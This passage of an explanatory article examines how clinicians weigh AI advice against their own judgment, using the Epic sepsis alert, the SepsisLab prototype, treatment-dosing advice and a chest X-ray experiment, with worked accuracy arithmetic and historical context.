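# When clinicians and AI compete over the same medical decision

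## How a clinician and an algorithm come to answer the same question

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a specific patient at the time of a decision. A simple example is a warning that two drugs interact. Many newer systems use AI to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease, which is usually the question the doctor or nurse in charge is already trying to answer. If the two answers differ, the clinician has to choose between them and is responsible for the choice.

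*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an everyday example. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document why, reassure the patient, and accept the risk that the tool was right.

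### The four steps of a diagnosis

Doctors rarely diagnose a patient in one step. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies a four-step account from a 2013 textbook by Sox, Higgins and Owens to sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The physician first forms hypotheses from the vital signs, the record and a physical examination. She then gathers data, mostly by ordering laboratory tests that bear on the most likely hypotheses, and tests the hypotheses against the results. Finally, she decides whether to treat, order more tests, or wait and watch, which she can do without naming a disease. Unless she treats, the process starts over.

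Miller (2010), who spent decades building diagnostic programs, also describes diagnosis as a process rather than a one-time matching of a disease name to a list of findings in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. Findings arrive gradually, sometimes over a long time, and doctors sometimes start a treatment partly to see whether the patient responds.

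Most diagnostic AI goes straight to the last step, taking whatever data the record holds at that moment and returning a label or a probability of disease. One likely reason is that hospital records store final diagnoses, so developers can most easily train and score a system on those. In an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Chen and Dhaliwal partly blame this long-standing focus on final labels for AI's modest effect on diagnostic error. They favor what they call wayfinding, which UCSF's *The Future of AI for Diagnosis* explains as reading the context and giving the diagnostician cues along the way.

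It is less clear that AI is ready for the earlier steps. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as GPT-4 that are trained on text and answer in text. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the models did well at the final diagnosis and worse at the differential, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. But an essay from Khosla Ventures claims that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at the differential too.

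### Yielding and holding out

Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians about a sepsis alert in their hospital's records system and described the result as human-AI competition. The AI gives its own judgment on a decision the clinician is responsible for, so the two judgments compete. A vendor can create this competition without intending to, even with a system sold as an assistant, by showing the system's output at the point where the clinician decides.

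The clinician can then keep their own answer or adopt the AI's. Adopting it is called deference, whether or not the AI is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that people are especially prone to it under time pressure or a heavy workload. Hospitals often bring in AI to relieve these same pressures. Under-reliance, the opposite error, is giving sound AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

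Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Clinicians cannot use this definition as an instruction, because they do not know at the time whether the AI is right. Complementarity means that a clinician and an AI together do better than either does alone. To detect it, researchers need an "AI alone" condition, in which the system answers the case without a clinician.

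A clinician may see the AI's answer before committing to her own, as a first opinion, or afterward, as a second opinion. If she sees it first, it is hard to know later what she would have concluded unaided. AHRQ describes the clinician's job as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and doubts that people review consistently, because they watch a system less closely the more reliable it is. The agency also warns that clinicians who regularly use AI may become less able to work without it, which is known as deskilling.

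Much of this research uses vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. Vignettes let researchers set the right answer in advance and give many clinicians the same case. But clinicians may weigh advice differently when a mistake could harm someone.

### Four measures of accuracy

A system can look good on one measure and poor on another. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis, and an alert fires for 40 of those 50 and for 190 of the other 950.

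- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags: here 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged: 760 of 950, also 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 40 of 230, or about 17%.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the system scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

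A nurse on the ward would notice the 17%, because five in six alerts would send her to a patient without sepsis. She couldn't learn this from the AUC, because it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is or on the score that triggers an alert.

### One hundred cases

None of these measures covers what happens after a clinician sees the system's answer, which is easier to follow by counting cases. In an invented example, a clinician and an AI separately answer one yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients. The clinician is right in 75 cases and the AI in 90.

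| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Clinician wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The clinician and the AI agree in 75 cases and are right in 70 of them. She has no reason to reconsider when they agree, so suppose those answers stand. In the other 25 cases exactly one of them is right, the AI in 20 and the clinician in 5. She gets 90 cases right in total if she always defers to the AI and 75 if she never does. Tossing a coin for each disagreement gives an average total of 82.5, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI does alone. If she always picked the right answer when they disagreed, she would get 95.

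So the pair beats the AI alone only if the clinician chooses the correct answer in more than 20 of the 25 disagreements. This would be hard, because the clinician's own first answer was wrong in 20 of them.

The same threshold can be found by starting from the 90 correct answers that deference guarantees. Each time the clinician overrules the AI, the total rises by one if she is right and falls by one if she is wrong, so the pair comes out ahead if her overrulings are right more often than wrong. Suppose she catches 4 of the 5 cases where only she was right, which is impressive, but also rejects the AI's answer in 4 of the 20 cases where only it was right. The total is still 90, the same as if she had always deferred to the AI.

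Suppose both the clinician and the AI are right in B cases, only the clinician is right in C cases, and only the AI is right in A cases. The AI alone scores B + A, and the clinician alone scores B + C. If the clinician picks the right side in k disagreements, the pair scores B + k. Complementarity requires the pair to beat both the AI and the clinician, so k must be greater than both A and C.

The AI could instead be the weaker party, getting only 60 cases right while the clinician still gets 75. Both are then right in 55 cases, only the clinician in 20, only the AI in 5, and neither in 20. The pair now beats the AI if she chooses correctly in just 6 of the 25 cases where only one of them is right, but she would get 20 of those by ignoring the AI. The pair therefore has to beat her own score, which again takes more than 20 good choices out of 25. The safe default is now to keep her own answer,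 which guarantees 75, whereas always deferring lowers the total to 60. To improve on 75, her deferrals must be right more often than wrong.

The share of good choices needed is lowest when the two are about equally good. If each gets 75 cases right, including 10 that the other gets wrong, then 11 good choices out of 20 are enough. Anyone who chooses slightly better than chance can manage that over time.

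When a real diagnostic question is open ("what does this patient have?"), the clinician and the algorithm can both be wrong in different ways, so sometimes they disagree and neither is right. The clinician might also think of a third answer after seeing both, so 95 is not a strict ceiling. The count gives every error the same weight, though a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are not equally serious.

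### From parole boards to the Greek oracle

The contest is older than AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared the forecasts of prison psychiatrists in Illinois with a crude tally of 21 facts about each parolee. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the human expert or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces passages in which Meehl cautions that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness, and that readers knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were.

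One of Meehl's studies looks like an early version of the 100-case example. In it, Melton had 14 counselors predict the grades of 543 college freshmen. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the result was only borderline significant. Still, the statistical table helped the weak counselors predict as well as the good ones.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were roughly equal in 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8, even though they had more information than the formula in most studies. The studies range from medical diagnosis to company bankruptcies, so these totals are not specific to doctors. Grove and Meehl also answer the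 objection, still raised today, that the two methods complement each other and so do not compete. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the reverse, "one cannot decide both to admit and to reject the applicant". This seems right for any single decision, but it does not rule out dividing the work beforehand, and Grove and Meehl accept a skilled clinician's rating as an input to a formula.

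The first medical "expert systems" matched human experts on narrow but hard tasks in the early 1970s, according to Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*. INTERNIST-1, which Miller and others built at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Its makers read the literature on each disease and gave every associated finding two numbers, one for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. To use the program, a doctor translated the case into a vocabulary that grew to about 5,000 findings, typed it in, and watched the program work toward its diagnoses. The whole process took 60 to 90 minutes.

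Miller came to think that this design misjudged what doctors needed. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, named it the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the computer gives a diagnosis and the doctor passively receives it. They held that such ambitious designs had helped to keep doctors from adopting diagnostic programs. Miller later said that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case gets difficult. The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, offered the same medical knowledge through a set of quick tools. A doctor could enter her own diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which findings she should expect but had not seen, and which were worth checking next. She still made the diagnosis, and the software helped her gather data and test her hypothesis.

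### Friedman's theorem

In 2009 Charles Friedman turned this attitude into a slogan for medical computing, the "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) states the theorem as the claim that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. This is closer to a design goal than to a provable claim.

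People often remember Friedman's theorem as a bolder claim. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) states it as human and computer together outperforming either alone, then says recent results contradict it because AI alone can beat doctors who have the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, though many of those doctors had never used such a system before. In the original 100 cases, Friedman's version requires the clinician to pick the right side in more than 5 of the 25 disagreements, while the bolder one requires more than 20. Payne and colleagues want to extend the theorem to say that a health system that "continuously optimizes" human-AI collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone. This claim is hard to refute, because its defenders could always say that a hospital where it failed had not optimized enough.

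Experiments, most of them not specifically medical, support Friedman's version and go against the bolder one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of them and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger update, puts that loss at 0.35 but finds a gain of 0.53 over humans alone. Results varied enormously from study to study, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with unaided humans also tested the AI by itself.

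Vaccaro and colleagues also found that humans and AI together did better than the stronger party alone when that party was the human, and worse when it was the AI. The break-even arithmetic does not predict this difference, because the threshold is the same whichever party is stronger. A plausible explanation is that people start from their own answer and change it only when persuaded. In the 100 cases, a clinician who does this starts with the right answer in 20 of the 25 disagreements if she is the stronger party, and in 5 if she is the weaker.

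## A sepsis alert in American hospitals and the prototype meant to replace it

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 the company released a model that predicts sepsis from the data in those records, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Zhang and colleagues asked their six clinicians about the model's alert, and all six had stopped paying attention to it.

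### How the alert works

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression. It multiplied each item from a patient's record by a fixed weight, added up the products and converted the sum into a risk score between 0 and 100. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes and alerted nurses and doctors when it reached a threshold set by the hospital. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms.

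At the six clinicians' hospital, a nurse had to acknowledge the alert by picking a response, such as that treatment had already begun or that she had notified a physician. She could also silence it for what one interviewee remembered as 15 or 30 minutes, after which it fired again.

### What the six clinicians objected to

The group consisted of five doctors and a nurse from emergency, intensive care and internal medicine, with 4 to 17 years of experience. Zhang's team recruited them through colleagues and then through the participants' own contacts. Each interview took about 35 minutes and started from a sepsis case the clinician had recently handled, so the complaints concern real patients but rely on memory.

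The doctors' first complaint was that the alert came too late. One emergency physician said that a department relying on the tool would usually be "three to four hours behind" its own doctors. The model needs data, and a newly arrived patient has few test results on file. Two participants said that doctors often diagnosed sepsis and ordered laboratory tests and antibiotics before the alert appeared, but hospital policy still required someone to answer it.

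They also received too many false alarms. The same emergency physician said she is normally interrupted more than 20 times an hour, and that extra, inaccurate alerts become background noise. This is called alert fatigue, when people stop paying attention to alerts because most of the ones they have checked were not worth checking. But the six disagreed about how often the model was wrong. One doctor thought it was wrong most of the time. Another said it was usually right but still not useful, so inaccuracy can't have been her main objection.

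The score was also hard to interpret. Participants saw obvious cases of sepsis with lower scores than less obvious ones and couldn't work out why. Epic provided a breakdown of how much each factor contributed, but it was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it, and she was among those who wanted more explanation.

Five of the six said they ignored the score because they didn't know what to do next when it was high or low. They wanted help deciding which tests to order and when. The last complaint, which Zhang and colleagues consider the fundamental one, was that the system was designed to help with the wrong step. One doctor objected that it "tries to just make a decision" and then leaves him to do everything a sepsis diagnosis requires. Another participant doubted that a risk of 10% or 90% would change the decision, but was happy for the software to suggest thinking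 about sepsis.

"Competition" is the researchers' interpretation of these interviews. The clinicians they quote complain about timing, noise and extra work, and none of them calls the alert a rival. The closest remark, that AI shouldn't replace a physician's care and decisions, is about AI in general. Ping Zhang, a senior member of the team, used the phrase again when The Microbiologist covered the project, in the same sentence as a complaint about "numerous annoying false alarms". A simpler possible reading of the interviews is that busy doctors will ignore an alert that is late and usually wrong, whether or not they feel challenged by it.

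### The 13% figure

Zhang and colleagues write that the module has a "sensitivity threshold at 13%", with a false positive rate of 87%, because its designers wanted to avoid missing any sepsis. These figures can't be right as written, but they make sense if 13% is the positive predictive value, meaning that 87% of alerts are false. A sensitivity of 13% would mean missing 87 of every 100 septic patients, contrary to the designers' aim. A false positive rate of 87%, in the usual sense, would mean alerts for 87 of every 100 patients who don't have sepsis.

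An outside test of the model supports that reading. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, using an alert threshold of 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations. The full count can be calculated from the totals they report.

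| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%, one point below the puzzling 13%. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before any alert and slightly less than double that after one. The AUC was 0.63.

Even these numbers overstate the alert's usefulness, because doctors had often acted without it. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The alert flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

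Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognize sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

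This dispute over definitions also helps explain the first complaint. The original model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a doctor's order for antibiotics could raise the score and trigger an alert just afterwards. The developer's test could have counted that alert as a success.

Michigan's result was within the range of other outside tests of the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences between patients explain some of this spread. In a comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

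### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organizations still ran the original.

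Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, where it was triggering live alerts during patients' care. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column of the table shows, only for patients the model correctly flagged, the time until a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

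| Health system | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The old model, which kept running silently, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new one did better at every site. So the complaints about lateness and inaccuracy were at least partly about that particular software, and Epic has improved it without moving to an earlier step of the diagnosis.

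Epic's sepsis scores from the first hour are unreliable for patients without a blood count, so the company advises hospitals to disregard them. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis during that hour and had no usable score. These patients were ill when they arrived, which is when the emergency physicians had asked for a prediction.

False alarms also remain a problem. The positive predictive values above treat a whole hospital stay as one prediction. A nurse responding to an alert more likely wants to know whether the patient will become septic soon, and Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially cuts the number of alerts but doesn't make each one more accurate. The study didn't look at whether patients did better. The alerts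 may also have changed when doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which the researchers used to decide who had sepsis, so the accuracy figures could be somewhat inflated.

An algorithm with a higher AUC can produce a less effective warning system when staff capacity is limited. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) showed that this could happen in a case study using past data from NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system that was considering replacing a rule-based alert with Epic's score. It can happen because the AUC depends on how the algorithm ranks all patients, while a team with time to check ten patients uses only the top of the ranking.

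### How SepsisLab works

In response to the interviews, Zhang and colleagues built SepsisLab, a prototype meant to help with the steps before the final decision. It still shows a sepsis score of the same kind as Epic's so that clinicians would find it familiar, but it adds a forecast, a measure of how much the missing tests matter, and a list of tests to order.

The forecast comes from a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network. It processes a patient's vital signs and laboratory results in the order they arrived, updating a running summary with each entry. It then outputs the probability, p, that sepsis will set in within the next four hours.

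A new patient might have a temperature and a blood pressure on file but no laboratory results. SepsisLab estimates a bell curve of plausible values for each missing result, draws one value from each curve, and computes the risk. It repeats this many times. The missing tests matter much more if the risk jumps between 0.1 and 0.8 than if it stays near 0.3. SepsisLab uses the standard deviation of these risks as its measure of uncertainty and shows it to the clinician as a gray band around the risk curve.

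To decide whether to recommend tests at all, SepsisLab uses a second measure, the entropy of the forecast:

e = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and falls to 0.33 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. The developers pick a cutoff, and the system recommends more tests whenever entropy exceeds it. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, the system would recommend more tests for any risk between about 0.2 and 0.8.

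This rule has a weakness because e depends only on p. Suppose one patient has had every test and truly has a 50% risk, while another has had none and gets 50% because the network has little to go on. Both have an entropy of 0.69, but only the second would benefit from more tests. The rule might also recommend no tests when a forecast of 0.95 rests largely on guessed laboratory values, because its entropy is only 0.20. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that handles doubtful cases differently. It checks whether a patient looks unfamiliar, perhaps because data are missing or wrong, and labels such cases "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. This reduces false alarms but doesn't suggest what the clinician should do next.

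Once SepsisLab determines that more tests are worthwhile, it ranks them by how much each is expected to reduce U, the current spread of the risk. For each missing test, the system draws 500 possible results. It adds each result to the record in turn, redraws values for the other missing tests, and measures the new spread. The average of these 500 spreads is Uᵢ, the uncertainty expected to remain after test i, so the expected reduction is U − Uᵢ. In a hypothetical case where U is 0.20, a lactate test expected to reduce it to 0.12 ranks above a creatinine test expected to reduce it to 0.17. The clinician sees the top five tests.

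She can then click on one or more tests to see how they might change the forecast. A dashed red curve and a red band appear next to the current forecast. Zhang and colleagues call this a counterfactual prediction because it shows results that don't exist yet. She can see how much narrower the band would become, which helps her judge whether a test is worth the blood draw and the wait. In principle, she can't learn from the red curve whether the patient is getting better or worse. The current forecast already averages over the results a test could give, so on average the test should leave the predicted risk unchanged.

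### The evidence for the prototype

The researchers first checked whether well-chosen tests could stand in for a full set. They used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, and hid all the laboratory results to mimic a patient who has just arrived. The network's AUC was 0.79 with no tests, 0.89 when the algorithm could choose 9.6% of the results, and 0.90 with all of them. The chosen tests also gave three simpler models most of the possible improvement. Logistic regression's AUC, for instance, rose from 0.72 to 0.78, compared with 0.79 with every test.

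The algorithm did well in this test, but no clinician took part. For the other half of the evaluation, Zhang and colleagues went back to the same six people. Each spent about 30 minutes with the prototype, which held data from ten past patients, five of whom turned out to have sepsis. They thought aloud as they tried its functions and then answered questions.

All six clinicians liked SepsisLab. The nurse said that a laboratory recommendation would be a better flag in intensive care than the existing alert because it gives her some information. There were also worries about the reliability of such a complex model and about too much information on the screen at once. But the prototype was built to fix these same six clinicians' complaints, so it would have been surprising if they had preferred the old alert. Nobody recorded whether they diagnosed the ten patients correctly, with or without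 SepsisLab, and no patient received care based on it. The evaluation therefore can't show complementarity, or even that the prototype improves on an unaided doctor.

In one of the most favorable comments, a doctor said that if the model needed certain tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." Zhang and colleagues present this as cooperation, but it could equally be deference to the model in choosing tests. SepsisLab picks the tests that would most reduce its uncertainty about sepsis, and a doctor who is wondering about a blood clot or a heart attack might need different ones. If she orders from the list without thinking, the algorithm has shaped her diagnosis before she makes the decision that is supposed to remain hers. Zhang and colleagues mention the risk of over-dependence but leave it for later research.

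A second paper, *SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested the algorithm more widely, on MIMIC-III, on a Dutch intensive-care database and on the records of 85,181 patients at Ohio State University's medical center. It also replaced the slow repeated sampling with a shortcut. For each missing test, the shortcut multiplies how much the forecast changes with the result by how uncertain that result is. If the missing values vary independently, test i contributes (∂f/∂xᵢ)²σᵢ² to the variance of the forecast, where f is the predicted risk, xᵢ the missing result and σᵢ its standard deviation. The full formula adds terms for tests whose results tend to rise and fall together.

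The shortcut assumes that the forecast changes in roughly a straight line near the estimated values, so Yin and colleagues trained the network to behave that way. On the Ohio State data, adding 8% of the missing values brought the AUC to 0.929 when the algorithm chose them and 0.811 when they were picked at random. The gap was about 0.05 on the other two datasets. Yin and colleagues also found that missing values were the main source of uncertainty for the first 15 hours after admission, which fits the clinicians' account of how little they know at the start.

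These experiments make testing look easier than it is. If the algorithm selected a test that nobody had performed then, the researchers filled in an estimate based on the patient's other data. About 30% of the patients in their datasets had sepsis, compared with 2% to 7% in the four health systems that tested Epic's new model, so the experiments don't show how many false alarms SepsisLab would cause on an ordinary ward. The paper shows the system inside Epic's software at Ohio State and says that an evaluation with clinicians was under way. No results appear to have come out since.

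### Does the step matter?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a better algorithm or a clearer screen could fix most of the complaints, but that a deeper problem would remain as long as AI focuses on the final decision. Their study can't separate these causes, because SepsisLab differs from Epic's alert in its forecast, its display of uncertainty, its explanations and its test recommendations. Any of these might explain why clinicians received it warmly. A proper test would give two groups of clinicians the same model for the same patients, but show one group only the risk score and the other only the recommended tests.

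Other sepsis systems cast some doubt on the argument that a warning about the final diagnosis is enough to put doctors off. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) also issues sepsis alerts, and two 2022 studies, by Adams and colleagues and by Henry and colleagues, examined its use in hospitals. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues count TREWS among the few systems that clinicians have accepted, after some early ambivalence.

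Sivaraman and colleagues suggest three reasons why it didn't. Hospitals could check its accuracy against known outcomes, it helped staff to coordinate and to decide which patients to see first, and a doctor who distrusted it could easily ignore it. Ignoring the alert was harder at the hospital in Zhang's study, where it meant filling in a response and perhaps seeing the alert again half an hour later.

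The second reason partly supports Zhang's position. The same message, that a patient may have sepsis, can serve as a verdict or a hypothesis. It is closer to a verdict if the hospital expects the doctor to start treatment or explain why not. If it only prompts her to take a look, it supports the first step of the diagnosis, which one of the six clinicians had said would be welcome. So the step an alert supports depends partly on the hospital's rules, which the hospital can change without buying new software.

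A sepsis warning system can gain acceptance without helping patients. Sivaraman and colleagues note that these systems have tended not to change treatment or patient outcomes, and they suspect that the warnings often contain no information that is both new and actionable.

### Negotiating with treatment advice

Sivaraman and colleagues tested AI advice about treatment, a decision that comes after diagnosis. They built a screen to show recommendations from the AI Clinician, a well-known model that suggests doses of two sepsis treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The model uses past intensive-care records to sort a patient into one of 750 states, then picks the one of 25 dose combinations that it estimates is best for survival in that state. Nobody had yet tried it prospectively on patients.

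Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each made decisions about four cases over video. The cases came from the records of real patients whose treatment was long over. The first case came with no AI advice, the second with a plain recommendation, the third with a recommendation and the factors behind it, and the fourth with a recommendation and a ranking of alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

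Clinicians made exactly the recommended choice about 42% of the time when they saw the advice, but they would have matched it 33% of the time without seeing it. Explanations led them to rate the advice as more useful, but not to follow it more often.

The recordings of what participants said as they worked were more informative than these averages. Seven ignored the advice in every decision, sometimes without mentioning it. Two accepted at least part of it every time. Three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and tended to accept it when they were unsure. The largest group, twelve people, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation, which a count of agreements and disagreements would not show. They accepted the fluids and rejected the vasopressor, or agreed with the treatment but not the dose, or decided to give fluids first and wait an hour or two before adding the vasopressor. They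 rated the advice's usefulness at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 among the other participants.

A dose is about as final as medical advice gets, so on Zhang's account this system should have provoked even more resistance than a sepsis score. Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored it completely, but half found a way to work with it, perhaps because a clinician can accept part of a treatment plan, which she can't do with a yes-or-no alert. Whether advice can be divided may matter as much as the step at which it arrives, though neither study tested this.

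The interviews support Zhang and colleagues in another respect. Eleven of the 24 said, without being asked, that they would want more information from the bedside. One doctor said that if the AI disagreed with him about fluids, he would go to the patient, raise the legs, do an ultrasound and then decide how much to give. Raising the legs sends blood back toward the heart and shows whether extra fluid is likely to help. The disagreement would prompt him to gather data, the step SepsisLab was designed to support. The AI Clinician had no access to the results of such an examination.

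We can't tell whether negotiation led to better treatment, because nobody knows the right answer for these patients. There is weak evidence that the AI's advice unsettled clinicians without convincing them. Clinicians' decisions matched the choice most senior doctors made 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only 6 fully followed the AI. The differences were not statistically significant, and the AI's advice in these cases was already at odds with common practice.

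### When ignoring an alert is the right response

This experience made some of the same researchers doubt the usual way of judging such systems. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) give four reasons to think that studies focus too much on whether clinicians trust, follow and accept AI, and on how well clinicians perform the AI's own task.

First, clinicians often rely on the AI only partly, as the twelve negotiators did. Second, experiments tend to give the AI an unrealistic role. In a study, a clinician might read a case and then consider the AI's opinion carefully, while on a ward the same opinion might pop up after she has entered her orders. Third, the AI's task is usually only part of what she is trying to achieve. In an experiment, a wrong diagnosis from the AI counts as harmful if she adopts it, but with a real patient it might lead her to order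 a test that reveals the true problem. Finally, people find uses nobody planned, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

When a sepsis alert arrives after a doctor has started antibiotics and she dismisses it, a study of reliance could record that she rejected correct advice, even though she did nothing wrong and following the alert would have changed nothing. A high dismissal rate therefore doesn't show by itself that clinicians give the AI too little weight. A tool's popularity, including the six clinicians' enthusiasm for SepsisLab, is also not enough to show whether clinicians give it the right weight.

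The argument can go too far, because if a system counts as valuable for any use someone finds for it, its makers can always point to a benefit they didn't set out to produce. It also matters a great deal whether a clinician follows bad advice when she and the AI are answering the same question and the answer decides the treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues accept this. They want to reserve measures of reliance for situations that resemble real work, and to judge other systems by the clinician's actual goal. For a sepsis alert, that would mean measuring whether patients get antibiotics sooner and whether fewer of them die.

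## Radiologists shown an algorithm's estimate for chest X-rays

Zhang's and Sivaraman's teams watched clinicians work with sepsis software but didn't score their decisions against a right answer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did score decisions, on the simpler question of whether a chest X-ray shows a particular abnormality. The paper is the latest version of results first released in 2023. The X-rays came from past patients, so the answers didn't affect anyone's care.

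The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the patient's history did.

### 227 radiologists and 324 old cases

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff at VinMec, a Vietnamese health care group. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

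The 324 patients came from Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely she thought it was, then said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. She always had the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, the patient's history, the AI's estimates, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

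The estimates came from CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to give a probability for each of 15 findings. The radiologists knew this, and before starting they also read about its accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its estimates.

A radiologist who has seen the AI's answer for a patient may remember it, so Agarwal and colleagues used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 different patients, 15 per condition. In the second, the VinMec radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of a patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Only the second and third designs show how a radiologist's answer about the same X-ray changes when they see the AI's estimate.

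Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital set the correct answers by estimating the probability of each finding from the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. Medical records were of little use for this, because most of these findings have no definitive test and doctors tend to investigate only what a radiologist already suspects. An enlarged heart, for instance, shows up only on imaging, in chest surgery or at an autopsy.

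"Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of experts. The panel had the patient histories, which favors radiologists who also had them and disadvantages the AI. But the results held under several other ways of defining the correct answers, including one that kept only cases where the panel's verdict was clear.

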